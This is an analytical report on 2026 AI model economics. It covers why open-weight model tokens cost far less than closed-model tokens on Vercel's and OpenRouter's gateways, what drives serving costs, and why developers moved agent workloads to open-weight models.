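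In August, the average closed-model token on the gateway cost about 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight token, a figure Vaughan-Nichols also reached. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the gateway's average, which was 14 ÷ 56 = 0.25 for open-weight models and 86 ÷ 44 = 1.95 for closed ones. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratio between the two prices could be between about 7.4 and 8.3.

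Vercel's use of list prices adds uncertainty. Discounts from closed labs would make the real gap smaller, and cheaper hosts for open-weight models would make it larger.

A customer who moves a particular job to an open-weight model won't necessarily save that much, because the ratio covers everything customers bought, including heavy use of Anthropic's expensive models on one side and DeepSeek's cheapest on the other. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. The discount is smaller among the best models of 2026. Mozilla puts the price of the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's.

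OpenAI's own models show a similar gap. Between 4 and 16 September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 71% of spending on OpenAI models but 27% of the tokens, so their tokens cost about 6.6 times as much on average as those of OpenAI's other models. The cheapest of these, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol for a ninth of the money, so an Astra or Sol token cost at least 18 times as much on average. Much of the price difference on the gateway is therefore between premium and cheap models, whoever makes them, and open-weight models are mostly cheap.

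### Why the average price fell by 23.2%

The average price per token fell 23.2% in August. A change in what customers bought is enough to explain the fall, even if no lab cut its prices.

Set July's average price at 1. In July, open-weight models had 36% of the tokens and 8.6% of the spending, so their average price was 8.6 ÷ 36, or about 0.24. Closed models had the other 64% of tokens and 91.4% of spending, which gives about 1.43. Now keep both prices as they were and change only the mix to August's 56% and 44%:

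0.56 × 0.24 + 0.44 × 1.43 ≈ 0.76

That is a fall of about 24%, slightly more than the real one. Because the published shares are rounded, the result could be between about 23% and 25%.

Prices within the two groups did change, but the changes roughly cancelled out. August's actual average was 0.77 on this scale. Based on August's shares of spending, the average open-weight token cost about 0.19, a fifth less than in July, and the average closed token cost about 1.50, 5% more.

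The rise in the average price of closed models' tokens is surprising, because many of Anthropic's customers moved to a cheaper model that month. The most likely reason is that the work that moved from closed to open-weight models was already cheap. When a customer replaces Gemini Flash with DeepSeek, the average price of the remaining closed tokens goes up, even though no lab has raised its prices.

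The calculation also depends on Vercel having counted the same models as open-weight in both months. If it added some for August, July's comparable share may have been 38% or even 43%, judging by the change in April's figure. If the added models cost about as much as the other open-weight ones, the change of mix would account for a fall of about 22% or 17% respectively, and even 17% is three-quarters of the actual fall.

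Most teams' costs per token fell by much less than 23%, if they fell at all. Kitson reports that what the median team paid per token fell by only 7.6%, among teams that passed 10 million tokens in each of the two months. The gateway's average counts every token equally, so the heaviest users influence it most, while the median counts every team equally. In July the median fell by only 2.9%, but a quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% and another quarter paid at least 20% more. Vercel says the first group had typically been paying well above the average and the second group below it.

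A lower price per token doesn't mean a lower total bill. In July, the average price fell by 13.6% but spending rose by 37%, because customers used more tokens. The price fell more steeply in August, but total spending would still have risen if the number of tokens grew by more than about 30%.

### Spending within the closed labs

Anthropic kept nearly all of its share in August even though customers turned away from its most expensive model. Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July to 4.9%, while Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, grew to 22.5%. Kitson takes this as a sign that a lab can keep customers who want to save money by offering a good cheaper model.

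But former Fable 5 users can explain only a small part of Opus 5's 22.5% share of spending. Fable 5's share fell by about 8 points, and if all that work had moved to Opus 5 at half the price, it would have added roughly 4 points. Much of the rest probably came from Opus 4.8, the older model with the highest spending in July.

OpenAI's customers were still willing to pay more for a model when they thought it was worth it. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models two days after it reached the gateway on 3 September. Over its first 12 days, it accounted for 7.7% of the gateway's total spending. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which launched two days earlier at the same price, accounted for 3.7% over its first 12 days, and half as many teams used it.

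Vercel also reports that the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times the average across all other labs in July, up from 3.4 times in June. That brought the premium back to roughly its level in April, before DeepSeek's rise, when Anthropic's shares (61% of spending on 26% of tokens) implied a premium of about 4.5 times. Vercel presents the increase since June as a widening premium and attributes part of it to Fable 5, which returned on 1 July after US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend it.

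### When open-weight models began to earn money

Between April and June, open-weight models' share of tokens nearly tripled, while their share of spending stayed below 4%. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%. More than 90% of that growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

Z.ai probably gained more than Moonshot. Moonshot's share of spending quadrupled to 2.3%, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points. Open-weight models gained a little under 5 points in total, so Z.ai must have added around 2.5. However, Moonshot's K3 was on sale for only half of July.

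K3 and GLM 5.2 are not especially cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which made up most of DeepSeek's tokens, cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average in July. Eleven times that price is about 70% of the average, which is close to the price of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and roughly four times that of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Customers who chose K3 or GLM 5.2 could have paid much less for a small closed model, so they presumably wanted something more capable. The two were still much cheaper than the best closed models. GLM 5.2, for instance, launched at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8.

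Customers still spent much less on open-weight models than on Anthropic's. For every $100 they spent on the gateway in June, they spent $137 in July. Spending on open-weight models rose from just under $4 to almost $12, and spending on Anthropic rose from $61 to $89, while spending on everyone else stayed at around $35. Anthropic therefore received about three-quarters of the additional money.

August's rise to 14% of spending came from volume. If the average open-weight token had still cost as much relative to the average closed one as in July, a 56% share of tokens would have brought in nearly 18% of spending. The share was lower because the average open-weight token became cheaper. So customers moved towards more expensive open-weight models in July, while August's growth was mostly in cheap ones, unless Vercel's August count included cheap models that it had left out before.

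### Are they taking routine work or valuable work?

These figures could mean that customers use cheap open-weight models for routine work and still pay closed labs for valuable work, or that they have started using open-weight models for valuable work too.

Vercel argued for the first reading in its earliest index, which covered April. It said customers spend more per token where a wrong answer would do more harm. Personal assistants used 40% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 20% of spending, because a mistake affects one user, who can quickly correct it. Coding agents used 20% of tokens and accounted for 22% of spending. Vercel expects back-office agents, which do jobs like processing a company's paperwork, to be expensive because their errors can cause legal or financial trouble.

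The April figures for back-office agents, 15% of tokens and 6% of spending, show the opposite, but they are almost certainly a mistake. The token shares in Vercel's chart add up to 120% and the spending shares to less than 80%. Swapping the two back-office figures brings both totals closer to 100%. The swapped figures also fit June, when back-office agents had 5% of tokens and 14% of spending, and July, when their share of spending was about two and a half times their share of tokens.

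Business and consumer products differ in a similar way. In June, business products accounted for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending, while consumer products accounted for 43% of tokens and 26% of spending. Business work cost about twice as much per token as consumer work in both April and June.

Anthropic dominates the expensive tasks. Vercel found that in June, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending in each of three categories, coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. In July it took more than 80% of spending on coding, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Teams may be splitting up individual coding jobs, using a cheap model to read files and an expensive one to plan the changes. Vercel describes large applications that divide work this way, for example by using a cheap model to sort requests and a top model for the reasoning.

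Shares of spending are limited as evidence here because they barely change when work moves to a very cheap model. Suppose a team spends $100 a day on Claude and moves a tenth of that work to V4 Flash. In July the average Anthropic token cost about 35 times as much as a V4 Flash token, so the work that used to cost $10 now costs about 30 cents. Anthropic has lost a tenth of its income from this team but still receives 99.7% of the team's spending. That share would be the same whether the work that moved was routine or very valuable.

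The amount spent on closed models is a better test, because it should fall, or at least grow more slowly, if open-weight models are taking a lot of valuable work. There was no sign of this for Anthropic in July, when spending on its models grew by about 46%. August is less clear, because closed models' share of spending and the average price per token both fell. Total spending on closed models therefore fell too, unless the number of tokens on the gateway grew by at least 38%. The number of tokens had grown by 59% in July but only 29% in June.

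K3 and GLM 5.2 are the best evidence for the second reading. Vercel calls them the first open-weight models to run "a meaningful share" of work that used to go to closed labs. By the end of July, requests to K3 were about as long, in tokens, as requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so developers were using the two models for jobs of similar length. Long jobs aren't necessarily hard, but few developers would give long agent jobs to a model that kept failing at them.

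Some companies have also described moving engineering work to open-weight models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34% and its cost per session by 52%. Its total cost has been flat since March despite much heavier use. Uber took several measures, including running open-weight models on outside hosts, so it's hard to say how much of the saving came from those models. Uber's engineers had been using tools like Claude Code, though, so this is the kind of work that earns Anthropic most of its money on Vercel's gateway.

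Ramp handles business expenses, so it can see what its customers pay for AI, including subscriptions that never pass through a gateway. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported in late August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated what American businesses bought, and that Ramp's data suggested "at least a minor shift" was under way.

The first reading fits the evidence up to August better, although open-weight models have clearly begun to do some of the more demanding software work. Later spending figures could change this assessment. By October, heise online reported that open-weight models processed over 70% of tokens. If closed-model tokens still cost 7.8 times as much, a 70% token share would give open-weight models about 23% of spending. A much higher share of spending would suggest that customers were buying more of the expensive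 open-weight models. OpenRouter reports that closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending on its own gateway in November, with less than a quarter of the tokens.

Open-weight models might also reduce what closed labs earn without taking their customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because they limit what anyone else can charge. Anthropic's 90% price cut for Haiku 5.5 in October could be an example, but it matched the price of Luna, a closed OpenAI model. There is less sign of such a limit among premium models, since OpenAI could charge twice as much for Astra as for Sol and still sell a lot of it.

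## Why are tokens from open-weight models so much cheaper?

In August, the average closed-model token on Vercel's gateway cost 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one. This is partly because the most popular open-weight models cost little to run. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for example, uses only a small part of its weights for each token and stores text very compactly. Competition also lowers prices, because any company can sell access to the same weights. But some open-weight models are expensive, and a low price per token doesn't always make the total cost of a task low.

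### What a host pays for

To generate a token, a host's chips fetch the model's parameters from memory and do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. The chips do this arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the parameters, so a chip serving a single user would spend most of its time waiting for memory. Hosts avoid this by batching, which means fetching the parameters once and using them for many users' tokens.

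Serving many users at once can greatly reduce the number of parameters a host has to fetch per token. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, so a host with one user has to fetch 13 billion per token. With 1,000 users at once, different tokens need different parts of the model, and the host may have to fetch all 284 billion parameters. But that fetch serves 1,000 tokens, so it works out to 0.28 billion per token, about 46 times less.

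Cheap tokens therefore depend on having many customers at the same time. A company that downloads V4 Flash for a few dozen employees gets the same model but will probably pay more per token than a busy host. Tokens can also be cheaper for customers who can wait. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a price page from the host Doubleword, lists about half off for jobs that can take up to 24 hours, presumably because the host can run them when its chips would otherwise be idle.

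Input is cheaper to process than output for a similar reason. The whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens at once. They have to generate output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The host also has to store numbers, called keys and values, that the model calculates for each token in a conversation and uses again when processing later tokens. Keeping these in a key-value cache avoids reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Users can share the model's parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache, so long conversations leave memory for fewer users in a batch. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) names these caches, together with the computation needed to process long inputs, as the main obstacle to cheaper service.

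### How V4 Flash keeps these costs down

V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 43 layers contains 256 smaller networks, called experts, and uses six of them for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, less than 5%. The host still needs enough memory for all 284 billion, but it does less arithmetic per token, and with enough users in a batch, most of the experts are in use.

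DeepSeek shrinks the key-value cache by merging tokens. After the first two layers, the model alternates between two methods:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every four tokens into one entry, then picks out the 512 entries that look most relevant and ignores the rest.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

For a request of 86,200 tokens, the sparse layers store about 21,550 entries and read 512 of them, while the heavily compressed layers store about 670 and read them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most.

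With a million tokens of context, V4 Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic per token and 7% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. Merging tokens could make a model less accurate, but in DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4 Flash beat the base version of V3.2 on most benchmarks.

V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash, stores 890 bytes per token in the part of the cache that grows with the text. DeepSeek says this is about a quarter of V4 Flash's figure and 1/437 of its first model's. V4 Flash therefore needs about 3.5 kilobytes per token, or roughly 300 megabytes for a request of 86,200 tokens. A server with 100 gigabytes of spare memory could hold about 325 such requests, compared with only about three at the first model's rate.

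V4.1 Flash also uses fewer parameters for input (8 billion) than for output (16 billion). Although it has almost twice as many parameters in total as V4 Flash, it does about 38% less arithmetic with its parameters when 99% of a request is input, as is typical for agents, assuming that none of the input is cached.

### What DeepSeek charged for it

DeepSeek saves the compressed cache to disk. If a new request starts with text already processed, the system loads the stored entries instead of calculating them again. This makes cached input very cheap to serve, and until mid-August DeepSeek charged one-fiftieth as much for it as for uncached input.

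The table gives DeepSeek's own prices per million tokens. The August output prices come from Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*, and the September prices come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). TechNode gives the August input prices in yuan, so their dollar equivalents are approximate.

| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
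|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, until mid-August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from mid-August, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| V4 Flash, from mid-August, peak | $0.015 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The steep August price increase lasted less than a month for V4 Flash. In September, DeepSeek (2026) retired the model from its own service and redirected requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which was cheaper. DeepSeek said the lower prices passed on the savings from the new design, but output still cost more than twice as much as in July.

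### Open weights don't make a model cheap

Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token by choosing 16 of 896 experts. That is an even smaller fraction than V4 Flash uses for each token, but eight times as many parameters.

K3 costs $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, $3 for uncached input and $15 for output. Its output price is about 54 times V4 Flash's in July, a far larger gap than the difference in size would suggest. Moonshot seems to have based its prices on those of K3's rivals. In September, each of K3's three rates was exactly three-quarters of OpenAI's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that K3 is close to frontier models in both capability and price.

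Some closed models are much cheaper than K3. Franzen lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, close to the peak rates for V4.1 Flash. Even Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is cheaper than K3 for cached input, at $0.20 per million tokens.

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't work out how much of a closed model's price covers the cost of running it.

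### Competition among hosts

A closed lab sets its own price, which has to help pay for research, including training the next model. A host that serves V4 Flash doesn't have those costs. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use, and has also published some of the software that makes its models run efficiently. If one host charges much more than it costs to run the model, another can undercut it.

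Many companies have taken up the offer. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 over the year to November 2026. On 10 October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 29 hosts for the version of V4 Flash that DeepSeek released on 31 July. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 for the newer V4.1 Flash less than a month after its release.

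The quality of service varies between hosts. OpenInference charged $0.005 per million input tokens for V4 Flash and $0.27 per million output tokens, but it produced only 15 tokens a second and passed three of ModelIndex's five basic checks. Sail Research charged $0.019 and $0.42, produced 35 tokens a second and passed all five. A customer who picks the cheapest host may wait longer for answers or get more errors.

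Competition also limited the effect of DeepSeek's price increase, because customers could get the same model elsewhere. On 4 December, V4 Flash cost $0.045 for input and $0.27 for output on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Both prices were lower than DeepSeek's own in July. They almost certainly came from other hosts, because DeepSeek had stopped serving the model in September, although the article attributes the change to DeepSeek. The listed prices also change a lot. The day before, the input price had nearly tripled while the output price fell. OpenRouter may have switched to showing a different host's prices.

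K3's licence leaves less room for this kind of competition. Larger hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot can influence what they charge.

### Are the low prices subsidised?

Low prices don't show whether a company is making money, and good evidence on profit margins is scarce. DeepSeek's price changes give a few clues. Its low prices began as a promotion due to end on 31 May, but that month it said it would permanently keep a 75% discount on V4 Pro, the larger model in the series. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that DeepSeek didn't disclose whether a better supply of Huawei's AI chips had made this possible.

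The supposedly permanent discount lasted less than three months. From mid-August, V4 Pro's output cost 27 yuan per million tokens at peak times, more than the 24 yuan it cost before the discount. Even then, DeepSeek remained cheaper than some of its main competitors (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

This could mean that DeepSeek had been selling below cost, but a shortage of chips would explain it at least as well. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that demand for computing was outpacing supply, and that Tencent Cloud had raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, three times. A company that can't serve everyone has a reason to charge more even if its old price covered its costs. DeepSeek's half-price off-peak hours also suggest that it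 was trying to spread demand over the day.

Other hosts' prices are more informative because those hosts gain little from promoting DeepSeek's model. In December, some sold V4 Flash for less than DeepSeek had charged in July. Some may be losing money to attract customers, but probably not all of them are. So DeepSeek's July prices for uncached input and output probably covered the cost of running the model, though not necessarily the cost of developing it. The case is weaker for cached input, for which Doubleword charges $0.02, about seven times DeepSeek's July price.

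Companies other than DeepSeek also run promotions. In September, LongCat-2.0 was about 60% off, and Google's prices for two closed Gemini Flash models applied only until the end of December. Temporary offers like these can attract a lot of token usage while they last.

### What one agent request costs

OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, and that 99% of the tokens agents used were input. At that share, the average request has 85,338 input tokens and 862 output tokens. If the host has 90% of the input in its cache, 76,804 tokens are cached and 8,534 are not. A 90% cache rate is realistic for coding, where Moonshot reports more than 90% on its own service, according to Notes by Lex's *Kimi K3*.

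With the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the bill for this request is:

- cached input: 76,804 tokens at $0.20 per million = 1.5 cents
- uncached input: 8,534 tokens at $8 per million = 6.8 cents
- output: 862 tokens at $40 per million = 3.4 cents

The total is 11.8 cents. Output makes up 1% of the tokens but 29% of the bill. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases, using Doubleword's standard prices for V4 Flash because DeepSeek no longer sells it.

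| | Nothing cached | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.78 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 26.9 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 71.7 cents | 11.8 cents |

The request costs about 92 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on V4 Flash without caching, and 48 times as much with 90% cached. The gap narrows because Anthropic charges a fortieth of its normal input price for cached text, while Doubleword charges between a fifth and a quarter. Both ratios are much higher than the 7.8 on Vercel's gateway because Fable 5.2 is one of the most expensive closed models and V4 Flash is one of the cheapest open-weight ones.

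The bills leave out any charge for putting text into the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists such a charge, at 25% more than the price of ordinary input. If Anthropic charged the same premium for Fable 5.2, the bill with 90% cached would rise by at most 1.7 cents.

Across all the models on OpenRouter, uncached input costs customers nearly 8 times as much as cached input on average, and output costs 28 times as much as cached input. At those ratios, caching 90% of the input would cut the cost of this request by about three-quarters. This helps explain why agents now pay less per token than people. In early January, accounts that behaved like agents paid $1.00 per million tokens on OpenRouter, and accounts that behaved like people paid $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agents paid $0.12 and people paid $0.41. Agents may also have moved to cheaper models, so caching probably isn't the only cause.

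### Cost per token and cost per task

Customers want finished work, and models use very different numbers of tokens to finish the same job. If one model charges $15 per million output tokens and another charges $30, but the first uses twice as many, the job costs the same on both.

K3 has this problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a standard set of tests on many models, and K3 generated about 130 million output tokens on them, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives the cost of running the whole set with K3 as $2,437 and compares it with other models in percentages and multiples. Converted to dollars, the costs are roughly:

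| Model | Weights | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $5,630 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $3,750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $3,440 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $2,437 |
| GLM 5.2 | open | $720 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $640 |

K3 was cheaper than the three most expensive closed models, but it cost nearly four times as much as Grok 4.5. It was also the slowest model in the comparison, at about 33 tokens a second.

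Costs vary just as much between open-weight models. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate software, one set of additional runs cost $1.30 with V4 Flash and $12.59 with Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, so the difference didn't come from long hidden reasoning.

V4 Flash also does well on cost per task. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the July version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting. No model Artificial Analysis tracked was both more capable and cheaper per task.

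But V4 Flash sometimes needs more tokens than a larger model. DeepSeek found that V4 Flash could match V4 Pro on reasoning tasks with a larger reasoning-token budget. Before the August price increase, V4 Pro's output cost about 3.1 times as much per token, so V4 Flash was cheaper for a long piece of reasoning only if it used less than about three times as many tokens.

A cheap model may also fail more often, and each retry adds to the bill. At the prices above, with 90% of the input cached, a job of 100 agent requests costs about 25 cents on V4 Flash and $11.81 on Fable 5.2. V4 Flash could fail dozens of times before its token bill reached Fable 5.2's. That makes it a good choice for jobs where software can check the result automatically, such as code with reliable tests. If an employee has to check each attempt, a few minutes of their time can cost more than the whole Fable 5.2 bill.

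## Why did developers move so much work to them in 2026?

Developers moved work to open-weight models in 2026 because the models became good enough for a lot of it, gateways made it easy to change models, and agents used so many tokens that the price per token began to matter much more. The timing suggests that better models started the shift, and that agents and easy switching then made it large and fast.

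### How agents multiplied token use

Agents' share of the tokens sent on OpenRouter rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% by November 2026. According to OpenRouter, agents first used more tokens than people in a day on 6 February 2026. The gateway's total also grew, so agents' tokens rose roughly 190-fold, from about 1 trillion a week to nearly 200 trillion, while everyone else's rose about 12-fold.

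Agents made only 21% of the requests in November, but their requests are very long because an agent resends its earlier work at each step. In October the average agent request was 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. That made it 24 times as long, up from 11 times in December 2025.

OpenRouter infers from behaviour whether an agent is using an API key, the code that identifies a customer's application. It scores each key from 0 to 1 on seven weighted signals, including how often the key's requests call tools, the time between requests, the number of turns per request and the number of tools the application offers the model. A key that scores 0.5 or more is "agentic", one below 0.25 is "human", and the rest are "mixed".

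In October, agentic keys used a tool in 80% of their requests and human keys in 1%. The typical gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human ones. These differences are partly a result of the labeling, because tool calls and time gaps help determine whether a key is labeled agentic or human.

OpenRouter warns that a label describes how a key behaves, not who is behind it, so a person could be closely supervising an "agent". If a company runs a chat page and a coding agent on the same key, both get the same label. And when a chat application gains a web search tool, its key may start to be labelled agentic even though people still type all the questions. Some of the rise to 79% could therefore have come from products that people chat with.

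### Did agents cause the shift?

More agent work means more tokens for every kind of model, so it raises the open-weight share only if developers choose open-weight models more often for agents than for other work. They have a good reason to, because a price difference that hardly matters for one chatbot answer adds up over many calls. In Constellation Research's example, an agent makes 20 or 50 calls to finish one business process.

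OpenRouter's figures allow a rough test of whether a shift in usage toward agents could alone have raised the open-weight share from 31% to its November level of 73–78%. If agents and other users had each kept the same preferences all year, a rise that large would have required agents to be sending about nine-tenths of their tokens to open-weight models already in December 2025.

Agents are unlikely to have used open-weight models almost exclusively from the start of the year. According to OpenRouter, only a few labs had models that could do advanced agent work well in January and February, and open-weight models reached that level later. Agents' tokens also cost more than people's in early January, which doesn't fit with near-total use of cheap models. Open-weight models may already have been somewhat more common in agent work early on. SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents*, written when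 OpenRouter handled about a trillion tokens a day, describes Chinese open-weight models as unusually common in agent work at American companies. But agents must also have switched models during the year. By November, at least about two-thirds of their tokens went to open-weight models, because agents' share of all tokens and open-weight models' share are too large to overlap any less.

In Vercel's data, too, agents grew for months without much of a shift to open-weight models, and the shift began when DeepSeek released V4. Agent work made up 59% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April, a share that Vercel says had doubled in six months, yet the open-weight share was still only 11% (or 13% in the later version). In May, requests that ended in a tool call had roughly the same share of tokens as in April, while DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% to 17%.

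### Did open-weight models become good enough?

DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this year's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

One way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score and find out how long ago a closed model first reached it. The result depends on what the score measures:

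- Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale.
- Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person.
- Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averaged the delay over 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis.
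- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model's score and the open-weight model that matched it.

| Comparison | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Epoch's index, average gap | September | about 4 months |
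| Mozilla, task length | September | about 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December | 177 days |

Mozilla also converts its figure for the lag, 4.4 months, into a difference in task length. The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months (0.8 of a doubling) means the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so the open-weight equivalent would be about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that for tasks under eight hours "either model does the job", but that is too generous, because a model at its limit on this measure fails half the time.

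Mozilla also found that open-weight models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's article gives good reason to doubt such forecasts. If the trend in Artificial Analysis's main index continued, the gap would close on 3 December 2026, but the average over all 18 benchmarks showed almost no narrowing. On that date, Raschka found that even Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind.

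Closed labs released several stronger models in the autumn. By late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Still, the time lag between open and closed models doesn't seem to have grown overall. Counting back 93 days from 3 December gives 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 reached Vercel's gateway. K3.1 Pro had therefore probably caught up with Fable 5.1, but not with Astra, which arrived two days later. Raschka's comparison may use different scores from Epoch's, so the fall in the lag from four months to three could be due to the method.

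### Where open-weight models still fall short

Open-weight models' weak areas include cybersecurity and professional knowledge work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 41%. This last weakness matters less than it might seem, because the average agent request is less than a tenth of that length.

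Programming results depend on the kind of work. K3 ranked first for building website interfaces when it came out, and almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol at using the command line (88.3 against 88.8). On real software-engineering tickets, it scored 81.2, compared with 86.6 for Fable 5. Mozilla notes that most of these results come from the companies themselves.

Few developers seem to find open-weight models too weak to use. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 17% named poor performance as a challenge with open models. Computing costs, security and maintenance were more common answers.

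### Good enough compared with what?

Developers probably cared more about whether a model could do their particular job than about how far it was behind the best closed model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared open-weight and closed models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The best closed model's lead grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Open-weight use on Vercel took off shortly afterward, so being close to the best closed model can't be the whole explanation.

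Developers were already sending most of their work to models that trailed the top scorer. The investor Tunguz (2026) looked at the most-used models on OpenRouter from November 2025 to May 2026 and counted a model as near the frontier if it scored within 10% of that week's best. About 84% of the tokens went to models that scored lower. The share going to models near the frontier fell only slightly, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. Meanwhile, the best open-weight model's score rose from 47.5% of the top score to 70.9%.

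So developers as a group barely lowered their standards. Open-weight models had reached the level of quality that most developers were already buying, usually from closed labs. Tunguz's data leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best models probably handle a larger share of those.

Developers haven't moved to the best open-weight models either. In early December, three smaller, cheaper models led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*: Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, wasn't in the top three.

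### How much does easy switching explain?

Developers can change models on Vercel's gateway with one line of code, and in July three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix. Vercel had already noted in its first index that customers showed no loyalty to particular open-weight labs.

Constellation Research reports that Vercel teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while those making more than 10 million used 35. A team with 35 models can keep using closed models while it tries an open-weight model on one simple task, then give it more tasks if the results are good.

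Claude Fable 5's suspension shows how fast a model's customers can change. When the model returned on 1 July, after three weeks offline under US export controls, its daily token use recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Many of the earlier teams had presumably switched to something else, though a few large ones could have come back and accounted for most of the tokens.

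AI models in general don't keep customers for long. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that after five months a model keeps between just under 10% and 40% of its customers, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software. The average model stays the best available for 41 days.

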